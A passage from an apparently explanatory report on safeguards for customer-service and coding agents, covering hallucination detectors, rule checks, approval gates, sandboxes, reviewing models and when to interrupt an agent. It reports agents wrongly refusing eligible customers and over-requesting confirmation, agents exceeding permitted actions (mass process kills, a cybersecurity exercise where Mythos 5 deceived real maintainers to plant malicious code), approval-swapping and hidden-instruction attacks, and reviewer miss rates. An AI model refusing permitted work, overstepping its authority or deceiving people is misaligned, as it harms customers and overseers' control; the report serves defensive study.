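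Obeso and colleagues also found that probes on larger models did better, and that all the probes did better on text from smaller models. Both results fit the explanation that a probe depends on what its own model has learned about the subject.

The furniture shop can't examine the hidden states of a model that it rents through an API, so it couldn't use the detectors in the CHORD pilot anyway. It could pass each reply through an open model with a probe, and the same probe could check both A and B. But this means running a second model on every reply, and the probes aren't yet accurate enough to rely on. On long answers, the best ones found about 70 percent of invented items while falsely flagging 10 percent of real ones. When Obeso and colleagues used the probes' scores to withhold answers, they lost about half of the correct answers in order to reduce errors meaningfully. Their probes also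 target invented things more than false relationships between real ones, such as the right sofa with the wrong fabric.

CHORD is a detector meant to transfer to new model families. It uses the relationships among parts of the hidden state (across layers, tokens and blocks of numbers) rather than what each number represents. Its training repeatedly holds out one model and favours changes that also help on that model. Its average AUC on unseen model families was 0.80. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, averaged about 0.70 without any training.

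### Moving a detector to another subject

A detector can also fail when the model stays the same but the subject of the questions changes. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained detectors on the activity of individual neurons in five small models, using questions from six subjects, including law, finance, science and moral judgement. The average AUC was 0.78 on questions from the training subject and 0.56 on the others. Transfer between law and science was a partial exception, with AUCs of about 0.7 in both directions. One detector trained on faulty computer code scored 0.21 on moral questions, so it usually rated correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones.

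Obeso and colleagues again had better results. Their best probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.90 on general questions and 0.91 on medical questions from a separate test. In Deng and colleagues' study, existing detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.68 when trained on six sets of tasks and tested on a seventh, with the same model throughout.

| Detector | What it examines | AUC on another model | AUC on another subject |
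|---|---|---|---|
| Probes by Obeso and colleagues | The probe's own model as it processes the text | Within 0.02 to 0.04 of the original | 0.91 on medical questions |
| Existing detectors tested by Deng and colleagues | The hidden states of the model that wrote the answer | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| CHORD | Relationships within those hidden states | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Detectors by Vaddi and Vaddi | Individual neurons in the model that wrote the answer | Not tested | 0.56 |

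The breadth of the training data may explain much of the difference between subjects. Vaddi and Vaddi trained each detector on a single subject, Deng and colleagues used six sets of tasks, and Obeso and colleagues used thousands of varied questions. This explanation is tentative because no study has varied only the breadth of training. The studies also define errors differently. Vaddi and Vaddi counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a wrong moral judgement, which is not a fabrication in the usual sense. An operator should retest a detector whenever its agent takes on a new kind of question, even if the model hasn't changed.

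### Quoting, checking and computing rules

In the Air Canada case, a link to the correct policy did not protect Jake Moffatt from the chatbot's false account of it. To guard against misstated rules, an operator can control the wording of the rule, check the chatbot's explanation, or compute the result in code.

To control the wording, the shop needs a versioned rulebook that stores each clause with a number, the exact text and the dates when it applied. When a customer asks about an order, the harness selects the version that applied on the order date. The model chooses a clause and returns only its number, and software inserts the text. This prevents any model from misquoting a clause, and from using an outdated version unless the dates in the rulebook are wrong.

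Quoting a clause doesn't stop the model from choosing the wrong one or explaining the right one badly. If the reply quotes "within 30 days of delivery" and adds "so you have until 5 May", the customer will probably remember 5 May, even if that date is wrong. The shop can catch this kind of error by giving a second model the clause, the relevant dates and the reply, and asking it whether the reply follows from the clause.

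The second model should not see the rest of the conversation. *Aegis* (Song, Su et al., 2025) found that models that had broken rules during a task could apply them correctly when the rules appeared on their own, and it attributes the original failures to distracting information. A checker from another family is a sensible choice because a copy of model A may repeat A's misreading, but the shop should test whether the checker catches A's actual errors.

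When a rule depends only on recorded facts, code can apply it. For the returns rule, a function takes the delivery date and today's date and outputs whether the item can still be returned, the last possible day and the clause number. If a lamp arrived on 1 March, the harness can add "returnable until 31 March, clause 4.2" to the order record whenever the agent looks it up. The agent then only has to repeat the result. A rule that requires judgement still needs a checker or a person.

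### Not applying a rule and misreading it

Song and colleagues examined 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 on five kinds of task. They divided rule failures into two subtypes. In an "invalid action", the agent does something a rule forbids, such as changing a flight the customer isn't allowed to change. In a "lack of correct action", the agent wrongly decides that a rule forbids something, such as upgrading an eligible ticket.

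A wrongful refusal points to a misreading, because the agent invoked a rule and got it wrong. If the agent tells the customer about the supposed rule, the error is also a rule misstatement. A forbidden action is harder to interpret because the agent may have misread the rule or never applied it, so the operator has to check the log for an attempt to state the rule.

The remedies also differ. A rule check inside the tool can reject a forbidden change, but it can't prevent a wrongful refusal, because the agent never calls the tool. For those cases, Song and colleagues computed eligibility in code and added the result to the reservation details that the agent looked up. The furniture shop could easily miss wrongful refusals, since a customer told that a return is too late may just keep the lamp. If the shop put a check only in its refund tool, it would avoid losing money on invalid refunds,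 but customers would still lose money when the agent wrongly refused them.

On the airline tasks, rule failures made up 21 percent of all failures by GPT-4.1, 42 percent by GPT-4.1 mini and 50 percent by o3. Because these are shares of each model's own failures, they don't show that o3 broke more rules than the others. The same changes to the tools and their outputs raised the average success rate of the three models on all five kinds of task, so they are good candidates for a common set of safeguards.

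The evidence that the rule safeguards worked is weaker. With GPT-4.1, rule failures stayed at 3 in 30 airline tasks after the changes, while errors in processing tool output fell from 5 to 2. Song and colleagues counted only the first failure in each run. Removing an earlier error can let the agent continue until it breaks a rule, so earlier errors may have previously hidden some of the 3 rule failures. There are too few cases to tell whether that happened or the safeguards missed the violations.

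### Chatbots and voting rules

In October 2026, before the US midterm elections, a larger study commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, on rules about how and when to vote. By late that month, it covered 151,872 answers about elections in 63 closely contested races, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026).

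McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported the October results for NPR. Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9 percent were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

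Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on Claude's website, McQue reports. If Anthropic is right, the figure may still be a fair guide for a company building its own chatbot through that interface, since the company would have to supply the missing safeguards. If the website results were indeed comparable, the safeguards there did little for these questions. To settle the dispute, someone could ask the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and record the model version and any web searches.

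The results also reflect how each service searches for current information, not just the model it uses. ChatGPT did much better in a different test by the States United Democracy Center, which found that its rate of verifiable factual errors on election questions fell from 8.2 percent to zero between fall 2025 and winter 2026. The two tests used different questions, and the October study also counted outdated answers as failures, so its higher rate doesn't show that ChatGPT got worse.

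Voting deadlines suit a versioned rulebook because officials publish them and the dates when they apply are known. An operator could use the same rulebook with every chatbot, but the benefit would vary. If the October rates held and the rulebook eliminated the errors, it would prevent about 333 bad answers per 1,000 with Claude and 100 with ChatGPT, enough to justify using it with either.

### Removing errors by deleting content

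When a check finds an unsupported claim, the simplest response is to delete it. Deleting claims can make a safeguard look better than it is, because a reply with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

Zhu and colleagues tested deletion and correction on the same flagged claims from the shopping tasks. Correction replaced a wrong detail with the value in the chosen item's record when it could find one, and otherwise could remove the claim. With either method, 5.3 percent of runs still contained an error. After deletion, the replies had 35.8 percent as many claims as the originals, compared with 59.3 percent after correction. The two methods kept similar shares of the originally correct claims, so most of the difference probably came from claims that correction had repaired. The 5.3 percent may be too low, because Zhu and colleagues measured the remaining errors mainly with their own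 detection procedure and checked only some by hand.

On the telecom tasks, however, deletion removed far more errors than correction did. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of suitable replacements in the records. A reasonable policy is to correct a claim when the record contains the right value, and otherwise delete it and tell the customer the information is unavailable.

The shop should therefore count both the errors and the correct, useful claims that remain after filtering. Removing the returns deadline from a reply avoids misstating the rule but leaves the customer's question unanswered.

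The table matches each observed error to a safeguard. "No" in the last column means the same design should work for any model, though the number of errors it prevents will vary by model.

| Observed error | Safeguard | Does the design depend on the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented order number, product code or package | Registry lookup, with a check that the entry belongs to this customer or is on a vetted list | No |
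| Real name used in the wrong place | Automatic replacement from a table of common confusions | Partly, because models share only some of these errors |
| Fact taken from another item or from the customer's request | Comparison with the record of the item described | No |
| Doubtful claim with no record to check | Withholding when stated confidence is low or sampled answers disagree | Yes, because the signal and the number of good answers lost both vary |
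| Invented name or date in a long answer | Probe on a second model that processes the text | Mostly no, but the operator should retest it on new models and subjects |
| Same error, using the answering model's hidden states | Detector trained on that model | Usually yes, though CHORD transfers better |
| Misquoted or outdated rule | Clause number from the model, text from a versioned rulebook | No |
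| Correct rule with a wrong explanation | Second model that compares the reply with the clause | Partly, because the checker may share the misreading |
| Eligible customer refused | Eligibility computed in code and added to the order record | No |
| Forbidden request granted | Rule check inside the tool | No |

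## Choosing safeguards against unauthorized actions

Unlike a false reply, which a source check can stop before the customer reads it, an unauthorized action may be complete before anyone reads the model's output. Safeguards against such actions therefore have to work after the model proposes an action and before the harness executes it, or make the action reversible.

### The path of a single refund

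Suppose a customer complains that a table arrived scratched, and the furniture shop's agent proposes to refund $80 on order 5512. The proposal is only text until the harness carries it out, which requires a credential for the payment system. A narrow credential works only for the verified customer's own orders and only up to $100, so a proposal to refund $800 would fail whatever the agent's reasons. Next, a rule check tests any conditions the shop can express in code, such as whether the 30-day return period has passed and whether someone has already refunded the order.

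A second model can then check what code can't, such as whether the customer wants a refund or only a replacement leg. If the answer is unclear or the shop's policy requires human review, a supervisor approves or rejects the refund. Finally, the harness can hold the payment for an hour so that staff can cancel it.

Checks that take little compute and give definite answers come first, so that people see only the actions that remain. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports figures on this effect from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can work freely. A second model reviewed the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Without the second model,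 users would have had to review all 720 requests themselves.

Each approval should cover one exact action and work only once. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built an approval system whose first version checked only the description of an action, so an agent could get approval, swap the file and run something else. Two of seven such swaps deleted a decoy file. After Jing tied each approval to the exact contents of the file, none of the seven ran. An early version also stopped only 77.8 percent of attempts to reuse old approvals, while single-use approvals stopped them all. For the shop, approval of $80 on order 5512 should not also allow $95, or a second $80.

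Codex is similarly strict when a user overrules a denial. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the override covers the exact action for one retry, and the reviewing model can still refuse it. But OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users can also approve a type of action for a whole session, which in the shop would let one approval cover the next fifty refunds. Standing permissions are popular because they prevent many interruptions. In June 2026, Anthropic found that nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow practically any command.

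### Running an action before approving it

A reviewer who sees only a command may not know what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command to clear old build files. The command's instructions are in a separate file, so in one project it deletes files that the computer can regenerate, and in another it deletes the source code.

The Caper system saves a snapshot of the workspace, runs the agent's command there with the network switched off, and records the effects, such as changed files and attempts to connect to the internet. A second model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

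On 682 coding tasks, 6.7 percent of Caper's runs ended in harm, compared with 14.8 to 21.2 percent for six existing systems. On 102 tasks in which Wu and colleagues had hidden the harm inside a tool that the command invoked, the rates were 7.8 percent for Caper and 35.3 to 94.1 percent for the other systems. Each of these tasks had a harmless version with the same command, and Caper blocked only 1.0 percent of the harmless versions. The main comparison supports reviewing a command's effects instead of its text, but it used a single agent model and ran each task once, so it can't show whether some models need this more than others.

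The shop could use the same method for changes to its database. A trial run on a copy would show whether a proposed cancellation affects one order or four hundred. The method wouldn't help with payments or emails, because restoring a snapshot can't recall them once they've been sent. The shop has to rely on a delay, a cap or an approval for those.

### Instructions compared with a gate

The simplest alternative to these safeguards is to tell the model to ask before it does anything dangerous. Jing gave that instruction to three models and presented each with 150 proposed operations five times, for 2,250 calls in total. GPT-6 Astra took the words "please execute this" as authorization and never refused outright. Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the opposite problem, asking for confirmation of legitimate operations in 28.0 and 62.7 percent of calls. Each model's five answers to the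 same case agreed only 48.7 to 71.3 percent of the time.

By Jing's count, the three models together permitted 78.1 percent of the openly dangerous operations. Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that no person is present and the agent will approve its own request. GPT-6 Astra asked for confirmation in 32.7 percent of all its calls, so an attentive supervisor could have stopped some of the operations Jing counted as permitted. The figure is a reasonable guide to the risk of running an agent unattended, but it overstates the risk for an agent with a supervisor.

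Jing's own design separates four roles. A planner proposes an action, and a policy gate allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. If the person doesn't respond, that counts as a refusal. An executor rechecks the approval before it runs anything, and an auditor reviews the records afterwards. The agent can't alter the gate, its rules or the records. It can submit an action as a form with fixed fields instead of a free-text command, which makes the action harder to disguise.

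The benchmark has 313 cases, including 54 ordinary operations and 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden one, for example by writing a file's location in an unusual way. Jing excluded five disguised commands that could not have run.

| Configuration | Disguised operations that got through |
|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

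The last step, the sandbox, is the most useful for an operator. It limits where the agent can write files and doesn't try to interpret commands, yet it stopped three-quarters of what the more elaborate checks had let through. The full system also refused 6 of the 54 ordinary operations. The gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox blocked them because it permitted fewer folders than the gate did, a mismatch an operator could correct.

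The 7.7 percent comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran disguised operations against the real one, 5 of 66 took effect, a nearly identical rate, but they were not the five that the simulation had predicted. One of them deleted a file on a different drive, where the sandbox didn't restrict deletions. The matching rates are therefore weak support for the simulation. More convincing evidence comes from switching the real sandbox off, which let through 45 of 88 operations that it had blocked. Switching it on never let through an operation that had failed with it off.

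Jing concludes that enforcement belongs outside the model. By design, the gate has no information about the model, so it reaches the same decision for the same action and rules whichever model proposed the action. An operator therefore doesn't need to know whether its model asks too much or too little. Jing has not yet tested the gate with different models doing real work, where they would propose different actions and the gate would help some more than others.

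### Fitting the questions to the model

Even with a common gate, the operator has to decide how many questions reach a person and how to word them. If the shop's agent asked for confirmation as often as DeepSeek did in Jing's test, it would query about 1,250 of the 2,000 refunds and cancellations each month, compared with 560 for a model like Opus 5. At two minutes per question, a person would spend about 42 hours a month answering the first model or 19 hours answering the second, nearly all of it on actions that the gate would have allowed anyway.

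The needless questions could also make the useful ones less effective, since Anthropic's testers quickly stopped catching dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. The shop could tell the over-cautious model which actions the gate already checks, and have the harness automatically answer its confirmation requests for those actions.

The shop can't count on a model like GPT-6 Astra to raise doubtful cases, so the gate has to refer more of them to a person. The instructions could add that a customer's request, such as "please refund me," does not authorize a refund. The approval screen could show the customer's exact words next to the proposed action, so the supervisor can see whether the words justify it.

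This is compatible with Jing's conclusion as long as the adjustments supplement the common gate, so that the gate still rejects a forbidden refund if the new wording fails. However, the case for fitting the questions to each model is only inferred from how the three models behaved, and Jing tested one set of instructions. Another wording might shrink the differences, as clearer instructions eliminated the cheating in Ozer and Nti's coding tasks. The shop should try a better common wording first and write separate versions only if the models still differ.

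### How often a reviewing model is wrong

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for the second models that review their coding agents' actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Other actions go to a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check reconsiders those the filter flags. Anthropic reports that the filter alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of "overeager" ones, in which the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorized. Adding the slower check reduced false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent.

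In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. In the shop, the same mistake would be to approve a refund because a customer said "sort this out."

| Test of a reviewing model | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
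|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real sessions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not tested |
| OpenAI, invented overeager actions | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Outside test of auto mode on ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The last row comes from BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarizes a stress test of 253 actions. The testers placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which made the tasks much harder to judge than ordinary work. Auto mode exempts some of the missed actions from review, but the miss rate was still 70.3 percent among actions that should have reached the reviewer. Anthropic's 17 percent is also uncertain, since it is based on 52 actions and has a 95 percent interval of about 9 to 30 percent. An operator needs to know how ambiguous its own cases are before using such figures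 to choose a reviewing model.

The two companies also disagree about what the reviewer should see. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve something, and removes tool results because they might contain hidden instructions. OpenAI includes the agent's visible updates and tool results but withholds its private reasoning. Anthropic's reviewer did worse on overeager actions when it saw the extra material, but leaving it out can hide information the reviewer needs. If the shop's agent proposed a refund on order 5512, a reviewer without the tool results couldn't tell whether the agent had looked up the number or made it up.

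Anthropic tuned auto mode's reviewer to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes it had seen in its own models, so auto mode is already partly tailored to them. A team that used the same reviewer with another developer's model would have to measure again how often it misses unauthorized actions. The team might also have to turn the review on. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, but agents built with Anthropic's development kit started in manual mode.

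The value of a review can differ greatly between models. At Anthropic's request, the testing firm Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents read, running each of 72 scenarios ten times. Without review, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 19.03 percent of attempts, while Anthropic's Claude models averaged 0.09 percent. With each company's own reviewer, the rates fell to 5.83 percent and zero. Review therefore prevented about 13 successful attacks per 100 attempts on Sol and almost none on the Claude models. The comparison isn't neutral, since Anthropic commissioned it and the two reviewers differ. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, which could have made them either more or less effective against its successors.

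Hidden instructions are only one cause of unauthorized actions, so a Claude agent may still need a reviewer. In a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs. It also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Anthropic mentions no hidden instruction in its account, and auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

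### Agents that went beyond a security test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published an unusually detailed account of unauthorized actions with real targets. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents were supposed to break into a simulated network, but they also had open internet access so they could download tools. AISI had also disabled the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the exercise and affected or targeted real people and organizations.

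| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions | Unauthorized actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived real people to get it accepted, but a human maintainer refused. Other actions were attempts to influence outside AI tools, and one agent left messages and resources that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) explains that both of Sol's actions involved real accounts and services outside the simulated network. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

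Mythos 5 crossed the boundary in 21 percent of its runs and Sol in 3 percent. Chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 2 percent of the time if the runs were independent, but they were not. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and one of Sol's two actions used something that another company's agent had left behind. The result is good evidence that both models can cross the boundary, but a poor estimate of how much more often Mythos 5 does so.

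The cause is also disputed. The instructions said which networks the agents could attack and named some systems as off limits, but they didn't say what the internet access was for. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who read the prompt, argues in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the models found loopholes and broke no rules. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise within its limits. That explains only part of the behaviour, since agents also went outside the limits in some runs with correct instructions. AISI could not be certain when the agents understood that their targets were real.

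Restricting internet access would have helped under either reading. AISI is adding finer network controls to its cybersecurity exercises and monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

### When a low rate is not enough

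AISI's experience is relevant to removing a limit because a model has rarely needed it, which is the most tempting use of a failure profile. Whether removing the limit is reasonable depends on how much damage one error can do and whether anyone can repair it.

For small refunds, it can be reasonable. Suppose all the unauthorized actions of models A and B are wrongful refunds averaging $60, and an hour of a supervisor's time costs $30. Approving all 2,000 proposals costs $2,000 a month. If the supervisor stops half of the wrongful refunds, the shop saves $900 with model A and $4,500 with model B, so approval pays for B and not for A. (If the supervisor stops only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, it pays for neither.)

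The shop could be underestimating how often A issues wrongful refunds. Its test of 1,000 conversations is compatible with a rate as high as 0.9 percent, or 90 wrongful refunds a month. At that rate, approval would save $2,700 a month, and the shop would lose a net $700 a month by going without it. But the loss would be small, a random audit would soon reveal it, and the shop could reintroduce approval the next day.

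Suppose the shop considers letting the agent erase customer accounts. Customers ask for this twice a month, and staff spend ten minutes on each request, so the agent would save about $10 a month. The same access would let it erase the whole customer database, which would cost the shop $200,000. Neither model erased anything without permission in 1,000 test conversations.

Access to the erasing tool is worth having only if a disaster happens less than once in 20,000 months, or once in 200 million conversations at 10,000 a month. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean conversations show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. Even a million clean conversations would be compatible with a disaster every three years or so. Model A's better record with refunds doesn't justify giving it access, because refunds are a different action, and a fivefold advantage would be small compared with the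 gap between the disaster rate the shop can verify and the rate it needs. Neither model should therefore have access to the tool.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel one order | Yes, if the harness holds it for an hour | Delay | Delay and review by a second model |
| Refund up to $100 | Not reliably, but the loss is capped | Rule check and random audit | Rule check and supervisor's approval |
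| Refund over $100 | Not reliably | The tool refuses, and staff decide | The same |
| Erase customer accounts | No | No access | The same |

A limit's drawbacks should be weighed against the harm it prevents. Otherwise this argument could justify any limit, because someone can always imagine a worse disaster. Keeping the agent away from account deletion costs $10 a month, but forbidding all refunds would defeat much of the agent's purpose. When an agent often needs a dangerous action, it is better to make the action smaller or reversible. Railway did this after the PocketOS incident by delaying deletions for 48 hours. Anthropic's scale of harm could help sort the actions. It runs from 0, for a reversible change to a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to the whole company, with deleting rows from a live database at 7.

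People may also turn limits off if they find them annoying enough. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated Codex users switch to a mode with no enforced restrictions, and Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. An operator should therefore set few absolute limits and put them where the people they inconvenience can't switch them off. The furniture shop can do this by never giving the agent's account the right to erase records, so there is no prompt for a tired supervisor to approve.

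## Deciding when a safeguard should step in

Blocking an agent's access to a tool works in every conversation, without a trigger. Most other safeguards have to react to a sign of trouble, and the reaction can do harm. A warning may make an agent that was about to answer correctly switch to a wrong answer, and referral to a supervisor may delay a customer with a valid claim.

### The break-even chance of failure

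Suppose a run has a probability p of failing if nobody interferes. An interruption rescues a fraction r of the runs that would have failed and spoils a fraction d of the runs that would have succeeded. It therefore changes the chance of success by

change = p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only if

p > d / (d + r)

If interruptions rescue 20 percent of failing runs and spoil 10 percent of sound ones, interrupting a run helps on average when its chance of failure is above a third. A better predictor can pick out runs that are more likely to fail, but those two rates depend largely on how the agent responds to an interruption.

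### One critic and three agents

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small critic model to predict from an agent's steps so far whether the run would fail. It predicted very well on new tasks, with an AUC of 0.94. They then used the critic to monitor agents built on three models. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60 percent, the harness either undid the last action and let the agent retry, or kept the action and added a warning. The team tested each method with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, for four versions in all.

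The tasks were 100 questions from HotPotQA (which require combining several facts), 30 harder assistant tasks from GAIA, and 202 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld. The table gives the success rate without interruptions, then the range across the four versions.

| Model | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3%, then 66.7–70.3% | 34.4%, then 23.3–31.1% | 14.7%, then 13.4–15.8% |
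| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0%, then 49.7–54.7% | 18.9%, then 8.9–14.5% | 5.8%, then 6.9–8.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0%, then 34.7–38.5% | 46.7%, then 12.2–16.7% | 16.1%, then 15.3–16.6% |

The same critic barely affected GLM on HotPotQA but lowered MiniMax's score by more than 25 points. Vasudev and colleagues report that interruptions spoiled 7.3 tasks for every one they rescued with MiniMax, and 1.5 with GLM. The formula needs rates, not a ratio of task counts, so putting in 7.3 and 1 gives an incorrect threshold of 88 percent. If the ratio describes HotPotQA, then out of every 100 tasks, interruptions spoiled about 30 of the 64 that MiniMax would have completed (47 percent) and rescued about 4 of the other 36 (11 percent). These rates give a threshold of about 80 percent. For GLM, the same calculation gives a spoiling rate of 7 percent, a rescue rate of 11 percent and a threshold of about 39 percent.

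The paper's pooled rates give similar thresholds, 74 percent for MiniMax and 38 percent for GLM. These are rough, because the underlying counts imply almost no net loss for MiniMax, which doesn't fit the results above. Both models' failure rates on HotPotQA were below their thresholds, so the rule correctly implies that interrupting them would not help. But GLM failed on 66 percent of GAIA tasks, well above its threshold, and interruptions still lowered its success rate. With only 30 tasks, that could be chance. It could also mean that r and d vary with the kind of task, in which case an operator has to measure them again for each new kind.

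Because p, r and d together determine the change in success, the formula can't fail when someone measures all three on the same runs. Predicting a larger trial from a small pilot is a harder test. In a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed 89 percent of the time and its threshold was 82 percent, so the formula predicted that interruptions would help. On the full 202 tasks, they did, raising success by up to 2.8 points. But Qwen completed only about five pilot tasks without help, so the estimate of d was very uncertain.

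Much of the harm came from interrupting at all. When Vasudev and colleagues interrupted Qwen at random, as often as the critic did, it succeeded on 49 percent of HotPotQA questions, compared with 51 percent with the critic and 57 percent with no interruptions. In every spoiled run they analysed, the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps. In one, the agent knew which star of "Roseanne" appears in "Scream 2", but an interruption made it search instead. After more interruptions, it ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax, the share of HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3 to 46.1 percent.

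The simplest remedy is not to interrupt the first two steps. Another is to run the task twice and choose the better result, which Vasudev and colleagues recommend when the threshold is above 50 percent. If the better result were always chosen, this would add 7 to 11 points on HotPotQA, compared with 4 to 8 for interrupting only the runs that were going to fail. The furniture shop could do this with draft replies, but not with refunds it has already sent.

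### Leaving time for self-correction

An error in the middle of a run doesn't always lead to failure. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop software. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6 percent of its errors without help, Kimi K2.5 60.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 65.9 percent. The median correction took two steps. Sonnet 4.5 also did better than 3.7 on tasks where all three models made errors, so easier tasks don't explain its lead.

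A safeguard could therefore wait two or three steps before interrupting, but it shouldn't wait when the next step can't be undone, as with a refund. Waiting should help more often with Sonnet 4.5 than with 3.7. Duan and colleagues also built a system that predicts which errors an agent won't correct. It identified 59 to 75 percent of them, depending on the model. They didn't test interruptions, so nobody knows how much the predictions would improve results.

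### Adding unequal costs

The basic rule treats a rescued run and a spoiled run as equally important. Let H be the harm of a missed error, F the cost of a false alarm that spoils a sound action, and c the cost of each check. A check is worthwhile if

p × r × H > (1 − p) × d × F + c

or, solving for p,

p > (d × F + c) / (r × H + d × F)

With H and F equal and c at zero, this becomes the original rule.

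In the furniture shop, a wrongful refund costs $60 and two minutes of a supervisor's time cost $1. Suppose the supervisor stops half of the wrongful refunds but also rejects 1 percent of valid ones, at a cost of $20 each in complaints and extra work. The threshold is then (0.01 × 20 + 1) / (0.5 × 60 + 0.01 × 20), or 4.0 percent. Among proposed refunds and cancellations, model A's error rate is 1.5 percent, below the threshold, and model B's is 7.5 percent, above it.

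| Share of wrongful refunds the supervisor stops | Threshold | Review all of A's proposals? | Review all of B's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0% | No | Yes |
| 30% | 6.6% | No | Yes |
| 13.6%, as among Anthropic's testers | 14.4% | No | No |

The two models can have different thresholds. If A gave more convincing reasons for its wrongful refunds than B did, the supervisor might stop 30 percent of A's and 50 percent of B's. The thresholds would then be 6.6 percent for A and 4.0 percent for B.

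An error in a model's measured failure rate can put the model on the wrong side of the threshold, though it doesn't change the threshold itself. The shop's 1,000 test conversations with each model included about 200 proposals. Three of A's were wrong, which is compatible with a true rate of 0.5 to 4.3 percent, and 15 of B's were wrong, which is compatible with 4.6 to 12.0 percent. At a threshold of 4.0 percent, B clearly needs review and A probably doesn't. Being wrong about A would cost little, because its true rate is unlikely to be far above the threshold. An error in r can be more expensive. If the shop assumed its supervisor stopped half of B's wrongful refunds when it really stopped 13.6 percent, it would lose about $1,100 a month by reviewing all of B's proposals. The shop should therefore test the supervisor with planted errors before it pays for a more precise failure rate.

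### Why most alarms can be false

Instead of reviewing everything, the supervisor could review only the proposals that a detector flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where s is the share of errors the detector catches and f is the share of sound actions it flags. The table compares an imaginary detector with the reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode, using the error rates that Anthropic measured on its own traffic.

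| Share of actions that are wrong | Correct alarms: detector that catches 90% and flags 5% of sound actions | Correct alarms: auto mode's reviewer (83% and 0.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% (model B) | 59% | 94% |
| 1.5% (model A) | 22% | 76% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 17% |

The hypothetical detector works equally well on both models, but A makes fewer errors. As a result, nearly four in five of the detector's alarms on A are false, while most of its alarms on B are correct.

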